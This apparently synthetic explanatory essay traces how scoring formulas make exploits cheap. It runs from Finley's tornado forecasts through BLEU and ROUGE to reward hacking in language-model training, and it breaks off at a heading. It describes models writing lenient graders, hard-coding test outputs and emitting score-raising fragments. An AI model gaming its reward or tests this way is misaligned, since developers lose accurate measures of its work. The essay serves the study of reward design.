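# How the mathematical form of a scoring rule decides which exploits are cheap

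## Scores, rewards and the cost of an exploit

A scoring rule is a formula that turns an output, and what people know about the right answer, into a number. Developers of AI systems use scoring rules to grade translations, summaries, proofs and answers to questions, and to train systems towards whatever raises the score. Usually the score rises because the system does what the developers want, but sometimes it rises because of an exploit, which is a way of raising the score without improving what it is meant to measure. Some exploits take much more effort than others, and much of the difference comes from the arithmetic of the formula. Meteorologists encountered this problem in 1884, in a case involving only four numbers.

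### Finley's tornado forecasts

In the spring of that year John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, forecast tornadoes for eighteen districts of the central and eastern United States. Usually twice a day, he declared conditions in each district favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pooled three months of results. Finley warned of a tornado 100 times; one appeared on 28 of those occasions (hits) and none on the other 72 (false alarms). He gave no warning 2,703 times, and tornadoes came anyway on 23 of those occasions (misses). That leaves 2,680 correct forecasts of "no tornado". Finley's measure was the percentage of correct forecasts, or accuracy:

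accuracy = (28 + 2,680) / 2,803 = 96.6%

Two months after Finley published, the geologist Grove Karl Gilbert replied in the same journal. A forecaster who said "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%, and could have done so "without any study of the meteorological record", in Gilbert's words (transcribed in Halbert 2021, *Library Series*). That forecaster would have made 51 mistakes, while Finley made 95. Finley would have had to eliminate 44 of those mistakes through better meteorology to match the forecaster's score.

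Other scores built from the same four numbers give a very different picture. Precision is the share of what a system produced that is right, here the share of warnings that a tornado followed: 28/100, or 28%. Recall, also called coverage, is the share of what was wanted that the system produced, here the share of tornadoes that had a warning: 28/51, or 55%. The F-score combines the two as a harmonic mean. In its plain form, F1, with P for precision and R for recall, it is

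F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = 0.37

A more general form, F-beta, is (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R), which gives recall more weight than precision when β is above 1. With β = 2, Finley's score rises to 0.46 because his recall was higher than his precision.

Each score has its own empty strategy:

| Forecaster | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finley | 96.6% | 28% | 55% | 0.37 |
| Never warns | 98.2% | undefined | 0% | 0 |
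| Always warns | 1.8% | 1.8% | 100% | 0.04 |
| Warns once, on a sure case | 98.2% | 100% | 2% | 0.04 |

A warning system can score well on accuracy by never warning, and on recall by always warning. Its best strategy for precision is to wait for a case where a warning is very likely to be right, warn once, and then stay silent.

Gilbert also proposed a fix. He left the correct "no tornado" forecasts out of the calculation, which gave 28/123, or 0.23, and then subtracted the hits expected from random forecasting, which lowered the score to 0.22. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce suggested recall minus the share of tornado-free occasions on which Finley had warned, which gives 0.52. Always forecasting a tornado and never forecasting one both score exactly zero under Peirce's score and Gilbert's chance-corrected score.

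### One edit at a time

Finley issued about twice as many tornado warnings as there were tornadoes. In *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, Stephenson (2000) calculated what would have happened if Finley had flipped a coin before each warning and issued it only on heads. Hits would fall to 14 and false alarms to 37, while misses would rise to 37 and correct "no tornado" forecasts to 2,715. Accuracy would rise from 96.6% to 97.4%, even though the coin contains no information about the weather and half the tornadoes Finley had caught would now come without a warning.

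Any scoring rule can be tested the same way, by making one edit that adds no quality to an output and measuring how the score changes. Cancelling one of Finley's warnings at random turns a false alarm into a correct forecast with probability 0.72 and a hit into a miss with probability 0.28, so the expected number of correct forecasts rises by 0.44. Expected precision doesn't change, while recall falls by about half a percentage point. The test requires judging that the edit adds no quality, which is easy for a random cancellation but harder for an extra sentence in an essay.

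The scoring formula also determines how likely a tornado must be before one more warning raises Finley's expected score. The chance must exceed 50% under accuracy, 28% under precision (the current precision of his warnings), and about 19% under F1. Under Peirce's score it must exceed only 1.8%, the overall frequency of tornadoes in the data, and under recall any chance above zero is enough. A forecaster who cared only about the score would therefore issue very different numbers of warnings under the five measures, even with the same knowledge of the weather.

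### From a score to a reward

Nobody in the 1880s seems to have raised the effect of a measure on the forecaster's own decisions, which Murphy lists among the questions that the debate over Finley missed. Glenn Brier mentioned it in 1950 when he discussed a score for stated probabilities. That score was an early example of a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they actually believe.

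In machine learning, scores are meant to change behavior. A language model in training is a policy, which assigns a probability to every possible output for a given prompt. Training samples outputs from the policy, scores them, and adjusts the model so that higher-scoring outputs become more likely. A score used this way is a reward. As Rogero (2026) points out in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, the reward is nearly always a proxy. User ratings stand in for helpful conversation, and passing unit tests stands in for working code. Reward hacking occurs when the policy learns an exploit during training.

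For that to happen, the policy must first produce the exploit. If one answer in a hundred contains it, sixteen answers to a prompt will include at least one example about 15% of the time, and sixty-four will do so about 47% of the time. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied 325 training runs on programming problems, with 16 to 64 answers per prompt, and likewise found that more answers could bring hacking on sooner. In one of its two set-ups, the prompt mentioned a grading function without showing it, so a model could write its own, lenient version. The reward was half a point for code that compiled and three more for passing either the real tests or the fake ones.

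However, some policies that hacked more often before training took longer to reach the point where half of all answers were hacks. In the other set-up, where the prompt showed a few example tests, wrong code that happened to pass them was fairly common at first and code with hard-coded outputs was much rarer, but hard-coding came to dominate. Putting easy problems first also tended to speed up hacking. Deng and colleagues suggest, as one possible reason, that the hard problems are then grouped late in training, where few correct solutions compete with the exploit. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) likewise attributes hacking to training dynamics as well as badly specified rewards.

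So the exploit must also pay, and what it has to beat is the rest of what the policy currently produces. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, makes this comparison explicit. For each prompt the policy writes several answers, and the method subtracts the group's average reward from the reward of each. If four answers earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25; the first answer stands at +0.75 and becomes more likely, and the others stand at −0.25 and become less likely. The average does the work for which older methods trained a separate model, as *RM-R1* (2025) explains. If all four answers earn the same, every difference is zero and the prompt gives no training signal from the reward, a limitation that *RePO* (2025) notes. (The usual version also divides by the spread of the group's rewards and by the length of each answer.)

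An exploit can do harm without outscoring the best possible answer. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyses a bad output whose reward is above the policy's current average but below that of the best output. Training can stall near this bad output, so real quality improves more slowly.

Many training set-ups use a KL penalty to discourage the model from drifting from the base model, which is the model as it was before the training in question. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, multiplied by a coefficient β (unrelated to the one in F-beta). If training found the best possible trade-off between reward and penalty, the probability of each output would be its probability under the base model multiplied by e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the total is 1. A large enough gain in reward would therefore make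 an exploit common even if the base model rarely produced it. For example, if the base model produces an exploit once in a thousand answers and the exploit earns one point more than everything else, it would end up in about 5% of answers with β = 0.25 and about 96% with β = 0.1.

### What makes an exploit cheap

A 2022 definition, restated in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), calls a proxy reward "hackable" if it ranks some policy above a truly better one. Skalse and colleagues proved that a score with no exploits in this sense is very hard to obtain. As *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) reports the theorem, a proxy is unhackable only if it or the true reward is constant. A proxy that ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does is also safe, but it is then equivalent to the true reward for ranking policies. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* observes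 that the existence of a misranked pair of policies does not show whether training will arrive at the worse one, or how bad it will be.

A cheap exploit gains more score per unit of effort, skill or change in behaviour than honest improvement does. The cost to a person may be hours of work, while the cost to a policy depends mostly on how often it already produces the behaviour and how far it must shift to make that behaviour common. Never warning of tornadoes is cheap by any of these measures.

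Economists have studied how people exploit scoring rules. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018) models people who divide their effort between gaming an evaluation and improving, and it characterizes when the evaluator's rule can lead them to improve. In a simulation in *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026), where people face a series of pass marks, no choice of pass marks induced any honest effort once gaming cost less than 28% of what improvement cost. The figure depends on the simulation's parameters, but such a floor is a reason to compare the two costs before adjusting the pass marks.

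Definitions of reward hacking differ in how much damage they require. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) quotes a definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, under which a proxy is hackable only if the policy that maximizes it does worse on the true reward than the policy it started from. This excludes exploits that raise the score but leave quality unchanged, which *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explicitly includes. The wider definition is more useful for comparing formulas, because even an edit that raises the score without changing quality shows what the formula rewards.

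### Faults of the formula and faults of measurement

Some exploits would work under any formula because the information fed into it is wrong. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2017 experiment in which people compared video clips of a robot claw that was supposed to grasp objects. The system learned to hold the claw between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grip it. Rewarding a successful grasp was a sound rule, but the judges mistook what they saw for one. The researchers dealt with the problem by adding visual cues for depth.

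In CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in the same collection, the reward was the game's own points, measured without error. The trained boat circled a lagoon, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20% more than human players without having to finish the race.

We can usually separate the two by imagining that every fact reaching the formula is correct and asking whether the exploit still works. The claw's trick and the home-made grading function of *SimHack* would no longer work, but the boat would keep circling. Finley also complained about his data, saying that some 800 reporting stations were too few and that his tornado reports were incomplete. Better reports might have turned some of his false alarms into hits, but accuracy would still have rewarded thousands of easy forecasts of "no tornado". Dharna and colleagues draw a similar line between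 flawed rewards and loosely built environments, but warn that the boundary is fuzzy, as it often will be when a language model is the judge.

### The parts of a formula that set the price

A forecaster can raise precision by withholding warnings and recall by issuing more of them. Precision divides the hits by the number of warnings, which the forecaster can cut to one, while recall divides them by the number of tornadoes, which no forecaster can change. Finley's counts ignore order, which does no harm in forecasting, but a score that counts the words of a sentence in the same way gives a fluent sentence and a scrambled version of it the same score. A ceiling on a score removes the incentive to continue after reaching it. If Finley's score had stopped rising at twenty hits, his other eight would have added nothing to it.

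The last feature is aggregation, the rule that combines partial scores into one. The F-score's use of the harmonic mean matters because the ordinary average of precision and recall would give Finley 0.41, less than the 0.51 it would give both the forecaster who always warns and the one who warns once.

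## BLEU: precision with a length penalty

BLEU (short for "bilingual evaluation understudy") scores a translation system's output by its precision against one or more human translations of the same text, called references. Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM introduced it in 2002 as a cheap substitute for human graders. A system can raise its precision by leaving out the words it is least likely to get right, so BLEU includes a correction that discourages short output.

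BLEU soon became a training target as well. Statistical translation systems of the time ranked candidate translations by a weighted sum of features, including the probability a language model assigned to the English. In 2003 Franz Och published minimum error rate training, which adjusts those weights to maximize the BLEU score on a sample of text. The method dominated the field for years, so weaknesses in BLEU's formula could affect what the systems produced.

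### The formula

BLEU counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. In its simplest form, n-gram precision would be the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in a reference. Papineni and colleagues showed the flaw in this measure with the output "the the the the the the the" and the references "The cat is on the mat" and "There is a cat on the mat". All seven words of the output occur in a reference, so its precision would be 7/7.

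BLEU therefore clips the counts. An n-gram earns credit at most as many times as it occurs in the single reference that contains it most often. "The" occurs twice in one reference and once in the other, so the clipped precision is 2/7. Written out in full, with sums over every sentence in the test set, the score is

p_n = clipped n-gram matches / n-grams in the output

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

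BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

BP is the brevity penalty, c is the number of words in the output and r is the number in the references. The score runs from 0 to 1, though researchers often multiply it by 100. The fourth root of the product is the geometric mean of the four precisions. If any precision is zero, the whole score is zero, which often happens with a single sentence but rarely across a test set of a thousand.

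Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, work through a sentence from a news story about a man named Orejuela, who was about to be flown to Miami. The system's output began "Appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane" and went on, after a comma, "which will to Miami, Florida." Counting punctuation marks as words, it has 18 words. Against four references, the counts are:

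| n | Matches | n-grams in the output | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 18 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 10 | 17 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 3 | 15 | 0.20 |

"When" and "taken" get no credit, and only one of the two commas counts because no reference contains more than one. The geometric mean of the n-gram precisions is 0.42. One reference has 18 words, the same as the candidate, so there is no brevity penalty, and BLEU would be 0.42 if this sentence were the whole test.

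### Word order

Only the longer n-grams carry any information about order. Seven of the output's 17 bigrams (pairs of adjacent words) match nothing in the references, for example "calm when" and "will to". If we cut the sentence at those seven places, we get eight blocks, such as "Appeared calm" and "to the American plane". Every matching n-gram lies inside a block, because a run of words that occurs in a reference consists of pairs that occur there too. The blocks can therefore go in any order without losing a match. This version also scores 0.42:

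to Miami, Florida. | taken | which will | he was | when | to the American plane | , | Appeared calm

In general, an output of k words with b matching bigrams has k − b blocks, which can be arranged in (k − b)! orders. In this example, that is 8!, or 40,320. Callison-Burch and colleagues applied the formula to the output of a strong system from a 2005 evaluation and found sentences with more than 10^73 orders. The number shrinks as translations improve, and an exact copy of a reference has only one block and so only one order.

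The words can vary as freely as their order. Since "when" and "taken" match nothing, any other words could replace them without lowering the score. The paper's examples are "black" and "helicopters". An output can also combine pieces of different references, and so contain both "carry" and "take" where the original had a single verb.

Scrambling a sentence this way usually leaves the score unchanged, so by itself it is not an exploit. But training on BLEU does not steer a system toward the readable order over thousands of unreadable ones. Some orders create new matches by accident, and searching for those would raise the score. Systems of the time probably avoided most of the scrambled versions because their features included a language model that scored fluent English higher.

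Callison-Burch and colleagues also looked for cases where BLEU had misjudged real systems. In the 2005 Arabic–English evaluation run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the entry that human judges ranked first came sixth under BLEU. English speakers had helped produce that entry by choosing among machine translations of each phrase and editing the result. In one sentence about an Iranian official, it used "will not attend" where a reference had "would boycott". Judges scored this translation 5 and 4 out of 5 for both meaning and fluency. A rival translation with about as many matching n-grams garbled who had accused whom, and got 3 and 2.

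Across all seven entries, BLEU accounted for only 14% of the variation in the judges' scores for meaning. Without the edited entry, the figure was 87%. The six remaining systems were built in much the same way and trained on the same texts, and most had been tuned on BLEU. In another comparison, judges rated Systran, a system based on hand-written rules, much higher than its BLEU score suggested. Callison-Burch and colleagues concluded that BLEU was suitable for tuning a system and for comparing similar ones, but not for comparing systems that work in very different ways.

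### A length penalty in place of recall

The brevity penalty turned out to make even comparisons between versions of a single system unsafe. Without the penalty, a system could score well by outputting only the few phrases that are almost certain to match, like the forecaster who warns only once. Measuring recall would normally prevent this, but recall is hard to define when there are several references, because an output containing every word of all of them would have full recall and still be a terrible translation.

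BLEU compares lengths instead. An output with 90% of the reference length has its score multiplied by 0.89, and one with half the length by 0.37. *Decomposability of Translation Metrics for Improved Evaluation and Efficient Algorithms* (Chiang, DeNeefe and colleagues, 2008) describes the ratio of output length to reference length, c/r, as a weak form of recall in which every word counts as a match. An output can therefore avoid the penalty with words unrelated to the original, although those words lower its precision.

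With several references, the length penalty also needs a rule for choosing the reference length. Papineni and colleagues used the reference closest in length to the output. Suppose the references have 10 and 20 words. An output of 16 words is closer to 20, so its score is multiplied by 0.78. Cutting the output to 14 words makes the 10-word reference closer, which removes the penalty. NIST used the shortest reference, which avoids this oddity but tolerates shorter output, and more so as references are added. Using the average length would penalize an exact copy of a reference shorter than average.

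The Orejuela sentence shows how the penalty is meant to work. Deleting "when" doesn't improve the English, but it removes one n-gram of each length from the output without removing a match, so the geometric mean rises from 0.418 to 0.446. The output now has 17 words and the reference has 18, so the penalty is 0.943 and BLEU is 0.420, almost the same as before. But in a larger test set, another output sentence may be a word too long. The total length is then still sufficient, and the deletion incurs no penalty.

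### Long sentences that make up for short ones

Suppose a test has two sentences, each with a 20-word reference. A system that produces 30 words for one and 10 for the other matches the total reference length of 40 words, so it receives no brevity penalty, even though half of one sentence is missing. True recall could not exceed 100% for the long sentence, so the extra words there could not make up for those missing from the short one.

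Chiang and colleagues proposed a strict brevity penalty, which caps the length each output sentence contributes at the length of its reference. In the example, the long output counts as 20 words and the short one as 10. The total is 30 words against 40 in the references, so the penalty is e^(1 − 40/30), or about 0.72. They tested this fix on three problems from their own work.

One significance test used with BLEU, the sign test, contradicted itself. A sign test compares two systems sentence by sentence and checks whether one wins more often than chance would explain. To apply it to BLEU, researchers replaced one sentence in a baseline system's output with the new system's version, checked whether the overall score rose, and repeated this separately for every sentence. If the baseline averages half a word too long per sentence over 1,000 sentences, its output is 500 words too long in total,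 so any single replacement can be 499 words too short without a penalty. Because the test replaces only one sentence at a time, every replacement can use those same extra words.

Chiang and colleagues ran the test on two versions of one system, which scored 29.6 and 29.3. The first produced 2% more words than the references and the second 3% fewer. Each version came out significantly better than the other. Under the strict penalty, the scores were 28.0 and 27.8, and neither version was significantly better.

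A stranger result came from tuning Arabic–English systems for news articles and weblogs. The researchers tuned one system on news, one on weblogs and one on a mixture. The mixed system was worse than the specialist on each kind of text, yet it beat the two specialists by 1.1 points when the texts were scored together. When they tuned the systems on the strict version instead, the specialists won everywhere:

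| Test texts | BLEU, mixed system | BLEU, specialists | Strict BLEU, mixed system | Strict BLEU, specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 47.9 | 51.1 | 49.6 | 49.9 |
| Weblogs | 16.3 | 16.8 | 15.3 | 15.7 |
| Both together | 31.5 | 30.4 | 29.3 | 29.5 |

BLEU pools its counts across news and weblogs, so a system can raise its score by writing more words where they are likely to match. News was much easier to translate than weblogs, and the mixed system wrote 14% more words than the news references and 13% fewer than the weblog references.

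A simplified case with single words shows how large the effect can be. Suppose an easy text and a hard text each have 200 words of references, and a system produces 200 words for each. If 60% of the words match in the easy text and 30% in the hard one, the combined score is 180 matches in 400 words, or 45%. Now the system makes every easy sentence a quarter longer, with half of the added words matching, and every hard sentence a quarter shorter, with precision unchanged. Scored separately, the easy text drops from 60% to 58%, and the hard text drops from 30% to 21% after the brevity penalty. But the combined score rises to 190 matches in 400 words, or 47.5%. The strict penalty would reduce that to 41%, below the original 45%.

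Weblog references happened to use more English words per Arabic word than news references did, so a system that used the same ratio for both produced translations that were too long for news and too short for weblogs. The mixed system therefore did not require source labels for its sentences.

Chiang and colleagues also gave a Chinese–English system rules that let it skip words in the original, and used BLEU tuning to set how heavily it relied on them. The system skipped about 8% of the words, and its test score rose from 39.3 to 40.1. It reduced a headline about urban construction becoming a new hotspot for foreign investment in Qinghai to "become new foreign investment hotspot".

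Some of that gain may have been deserved, because Chinese has particles and measure words that often have no English counterpart, and the number of matching n-grams had risen along with precision. To isolate the undeserved part, the researchers built a version that could only keep or delete whole sentences. It could not move information from a deleted sentence into another one, so each deletion lost information. This version deleted 10.2% of the words in the tuning set and 8.6% in the test set. Its score stayed at 37.7 on the tuning set and fell from 39.3 to 39.1 on the test set, which was not a significant change.

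Under the strict penalty, the same sentence deletions lowered the test-set score by 2.4 points. Tuning the system on the strict score almost stopped it from deleting sentences. Word deletion fell only to about 5%, but no longer made a significant difference on the test set. The strict penalty therefore removed the incentive to drop whole sentences and weakened the incentive to drop words.

The strict penalty changes only how lengths are added up, while precision still pools matches and words across the whole test. Chiang and colleagues point out that problems like the sign test's cannot arise if a score is a weighted average of sentence scores and the system cannot influence the weights. Pooled precision fails this condition because a longer output gives its sentence more weight. Their second score, the 4-gram recognition rate, was designed to meet it. It counts matching runs of one to four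 words, subtracts a point for every inserted word, and divides by the number of such runs in the reference, which the system cannot change.

Both repairs agreed with human judges better than BLEU did on the systems from a 2007 evaluation. The average correlation was 72% for both the strict version and the recognition rate, compared with 67% for BLEU. Of the other settings then tried for the recognition rate, one reached 79%, but it gave 0.9 points for every inserted word, so a system could have raised its score indefinitely by adding nonsense. The researchers blamed the small number of systems in the sample and suggested adding a few deliberately bad ones with very short or very long output. A high correlation with human judgment is little evidence of how easy an exploit is if the systems measured are not trying it.

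### Scoring one sentence at a time

Scoring each sentence separately would stop long sentences from making up for short ones, but it creates a different length problem. Some newer tuning methods needed sentence scores anyway, including pairwise ranking optimization (PRO), which compares pairs of candidate translations of the same sentence and adjusts the system's weights to rank the higher-scoring one first. Plain BLEU gives zero to any sentence without a matching 4-gram, so PRO used a smoothed version, BLEU+1, which adds one to both the match count and the total for every n-gram length.

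In *Optimizing for Sentence-Level BLEU+1 Yields Short Translations*, Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel (2012) investigated why PRO's translations were too short. One cause was that the smoothing raised the precisions but left the brevity penalty unchanged. In the Orejuela sentence, for example, deleting the final full stop, which matches the references, lowers the geometric mean by 13% under plain BLEU but by only 9% under BLEU+1. The brevity penalty for the lost word is 6% either way. Deleting the unmatched "when" raises the geometric mean by a little over 6% under both versions. Smoothing therefore reduces the score lost by dropping correct words but barely changes the score gained by dropping wrong ones.

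The obvious repair was to add one to the reference length as well, which Nakov and colleagues tried on three Arabic–English set-ups. In the set-up that gained most, output on the tuning set rose from 95.2% to 99.1% of the reference length, and ordinary BLEU on the test set rose by 0.65 points. The other two gained 0.20 and 0.04 points. Nakov and colleagues measured success with BLEU and had no human ratings, so their results show that the repair restored the formula's balance, but not how much better the translations were.

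Scoring each sentence alone was another cause of the short output. Under this scoring, a sentence that is too long loses precision and gains nothing from its extra length, even if the output for the whole test set is too short. When the researchers replaced BLEU+1 with a version of BLEU that scores each sentence together with others, PRO produced output of exactly the right total length. MIRA, a different tuning method, normally got the length right, but its output also became too short when it used sentence-level BLEU+1. It was less short than PRO's, which suggests that PRO's own procedure contributed to the problem.

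Another proposed fix let the brevity penalty rise above 1, so that extra length raised the score. On the NIST texts, this brought the length closer to the target and raised BLEU by 0.36 points. In the other two set-ups, it made the output too long and lowered BLEU by 0.71 and 0.05 points.

The pooling that let Chiang's systems neglect difficult sentences thus also kept the overall length right in these experiments. A score for single sentences must balance precision and length correctly within each sentence, because nothing else can correct an imbalance.

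### Current use

BLEU has since been used outside translation. *BLEUBERI* (2025) used GRPO to train language models to follow instructions, with BLEU against one or more reference answers as the reward. On four benchmarks, these models performed comparably to models trained with a learned reward model. BLEU agreed best with learned reward models on writing and code, and poorly on mathematics, where the same answer can take many forms. *BLEUBERI* scores each answer separately, so a long answer to one prompt cannot compensate for a short answer to another.

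In machine translation itself, BLEU is now mostly a baseline. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) found in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* that language models acting as judges ranked whole systems best, while older methods that compare the output with a reference did best on individual passages. WMT (2026), the field's main annual conference, planned to have people evaluate nearly all submissions to its 2026 translation task and to publish no preliminary automatic ranking.

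## ROUGE and SPICE: counting matched content in summaries and captions

ROUGE (recall-oriented understudy for gisting evaluation), the standard automatic score for summaries, originally divided matches by the length of a human reference, so its users had to guard against overly long summaries. BLEU divides by the length of the output instead, and its designers had to add a penalty for short outputs. *ROUGE* (Lin, 2004) tested the score on data from the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a series of summarization contests for which even a simple manual evaluation would take over 3,000 hours.

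### Matches with and without word order

ROUGE-N is the recall of n-grams:

ROUGE-N = matching n-grams / n-grams in the reference

It clips repeated n-grams, as BLEU does. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs.

ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other words come between them. Dividing its length by the number of words in the reference gives recall, and dividing by the number in the output gives precision. ROUGE-L combines the two into an F-score.

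Lin's example has the reference "police killed the gunman". Each output below also has four words, so recall, precision and F1 are all the same:

| Output | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| police kill the gunman | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| the gunman kill police | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| the gunman police killed | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| gunman the killed police | 1.00 | 0 | 0.25 |

The last output is the reference with its words in reverse order, and it gets a perfect ROUGE-1 score. The second output swaps the killer and the victim, but it scores lower than the first only on ROUGE-L.

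ROUGE-L is less strict about word order when a summary has several sentences. Lin's version for whole summaries compares each reference sentence with every output sentence separately, then pools the matched words. If the output is "Gunman. The. Killed. Police.", each one-word sentence matches a different word of the reference, so together they match all four. Adding full stops raises the backwards sentence's score from 0.25 to 1.

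### The price of an extra word

In one version of CNN/Daily Mail, a collection of news stories with bullet-point highlights, the average article has 632 words and the average reference summary has 53. If an article and reference have these lengths and every word of the reference occurs in the article, a system that copies the whole article gets a ROUGE-1 recall of 100%, a precision of 8% (53/632) and an F1 of 15%. A 53-word summary with 24 matching words gets 45% for recall, precision and F1. *Universal Evasion Attacks on Summarization Scoring* (Mu and Lim, 2022) reports that in practice only about three quarters of the reference's words appear in the article. Copying would then give a recall of about 75%, still much higher than the summary's 45%.

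If an output of c words has M matches with a reference of r words, its F1 is 2M/(c + r). Adding a word raises expected F1 if the word's chance of matching is above M/(c + r), which is half the current F1. The same threshold applies to Finley's tornado warnings. At an F1 of 45%, the word needs a chance above about 23%, whereas any chance above zero raises expected recall.

DUC used recall alone, but it set target lengths. Summaries of single documents were about 100 words long in 2001 and 2002, and about 10 in 2003. Summaries of several documents ranged from 10 to 400 words. A system that must write 100 words cannot copy the whole article, and it can raise its recall only by replacing words with others that are more likely to match.

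Even with a length limit, ROUGE recall rewards using all the space. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) reports scores on *New York Times* articles with every output cut to the length of its reference. Copying the article's opening words up to the limit gave a ROUGE-1 recall of 35.7%, while copying its opening sentences gave 28.6%, presumably because whole sentences left some of the space unused. The paper's trained system reached 42.9%.

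METEOR, a translation score that Satanjeev Banerjee and Alon Lavie published in 2005, combines precision (P) and recall (R) but gives recall much more weight. It matches single words, including synonyms and words with the same stem. The original version takes the weighted average 10PR/(R + 9P), which is F-beta with β = 3, and reduces it by up to half when the matches are scattered. An extra word is expected to raise this average if its chance of matching is above a tenth of the average's current value, whereas F1 requires a chance above half its current value. Suppose a 20-word output matches 10 words of a 20-word reference. Adding 20 words with only two further matches lowers F1 from 0.50 to 0.40 but raises METEOR's average from 0.50 to 0.55.

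### Training on ROUGE-L

By 2017, researchers were training neural networks to write summaries word by word, and usually scored them with the F1 form of ROUGE. Mu and Lim suggest that this change in the task exposed a weakness in the score. Earlier systems mostly selected whole sentences from the article, so their output was nearly always fluent regardless of what the score ignored. When a network chooses every word, its output may not be fluent.

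Paulus and colleagues first trained a network to imitate the CNN/Daily Mail reference summaries word by word, then trained it further with ROUGE-L as the reward. For each article, the network wrote one summary by sampling and another by always taking the most probable next word. If the sampled summary scored higher, training made its words more likely. This resembles GRPO, except that the sample's score is compared with the score of one other summary instead of a group average.

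To find out whether the summaries had improved, the researchers showed five raters 100 test articles, each with its reference and the systems' summaries side by side, without labels. Each rater scored every summary from 1 to 10 for readability and for relevance, meaning how well it captured the important parts of the article.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
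| Imitation only | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both together | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The reward produced the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores and the least readable summaries. The most common fault was short, broken-off sentences near the end. A summary about the racing driver Jenson Button began well but finished "The race. To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." It also placed Button ahead of a rival in a race he never started, yet its ROUGE-1 score was 50, against 42 for the summary from the model trained only by imitation.

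The arithmetic of F1 suggests why the fragments raised the score. With ROUGE-L near 39%, adding a word raised the expected score if the word had more than about a 20% chance of lengthening the match, and common words such as "in" and "and" may often have met that threshold. If the reward used the version for whole summaries, the full stops would also have helped by letting words match out of order. When Paulus and colleagues tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length. ROUGE-2 scores are around 15%, so the threshold is only about 8%, although matching word pairs are also harder to find.

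Their repair was to train on both objectives at once:

loss = γ × (ROUGE-L loss) + (1 − γ) × (imitation loss)

They set γ to 0.9984. This puts little weight on the imitation loss, but γ also has to compensate for the different sizes of the two losses. The imitation loss penalizes word sequences that would be improbable in a human summary, such as a string of fragments. Language models had a similar role in the translation systems tuned on BLEU. The mixed system lost some of the gain in ROUGE-L but received the best ratings of the three. It was still unreliable about facts, and its summary of the same article described Button as the team-mate of someone he did not drive with.

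Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019), in *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, used the ROUGE-L reward on a different network and found a larger drop. ROUGE-1 rose from 42.2 to 45.6, but in ratings by three English speakers on 50 articles, readability fell from 7.07 to 2.14 and relevance from 5.82 to 5.48. The summaries often started sensibly and then became meaningless. The researchers describe all their reward-trained systems as using a mixed objective, so an imitation term does not guarantee readable text.

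They had more success with a different reward, which combined ROUGE-L with a reading test. A program blanked out names in sentences from the article, and a question-answering model tried to recover them from the summary. The reward depended on how much the model's answers overlapped with the right ones, and on the probability it gave the right ones. Fragments are less useful under this reward because the question-answering model must find the answer in the summary. Weights fitted to human ratings gave a readability score of 6.96 and a relevance score of 6.21. Equal weights gave ROUGE-L more influence and lowered readability to 5.94.

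### Choosing the best of many summaries

Optimizing ROUGE can also fail without any further training. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used best-of-N, in which a model writes N summaries of the same text and the highest-scoring one is selected. The model had been trained on human-written summaries of Reddit posts, and N went up to 2,048. Because best-of-N does not change the model, the selected summary is always one it could have written anyway.

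They compared selection by ROUGE with selection by reward models, which are networks trained to predict which of two summaries people will prefer. Human approval of the ROUGE selections peaked at a smaller N and a substantially lower level. Beyond that peak, summaries with higher ROUGE scores tended to be worse. Reward models could also be over-optimized. When the researchers used reinforcement learning to optimize summaries very strongly for an early reward model's score, the model's predictions eventually tended to be the opposite of people's preferences.

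ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries improved. It agreed with human choices about 57% of the time when both summaries came from models trained by imitation. For summaries from a model trained on human feedback, agreement fell to about 50%, which is chance level.

Some of ROUGE's problems come from the references rather than the formula, because a system that matches a flawed reference perfectly also reproduces its flaws. Human raters gave the CNN/Daily Mail references an average of 5.54 out of 7 and the first three sentences of the article 6.23. Length explained most of that gap, but a small difference remained after adjusting for it. Stiennon and colleagues examined 20 cases in which the raters had strongly preferred the opening sentences. Thirteen of the references left out a key point, and ten contained information that was not in the article.

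### High scores from broken sentences

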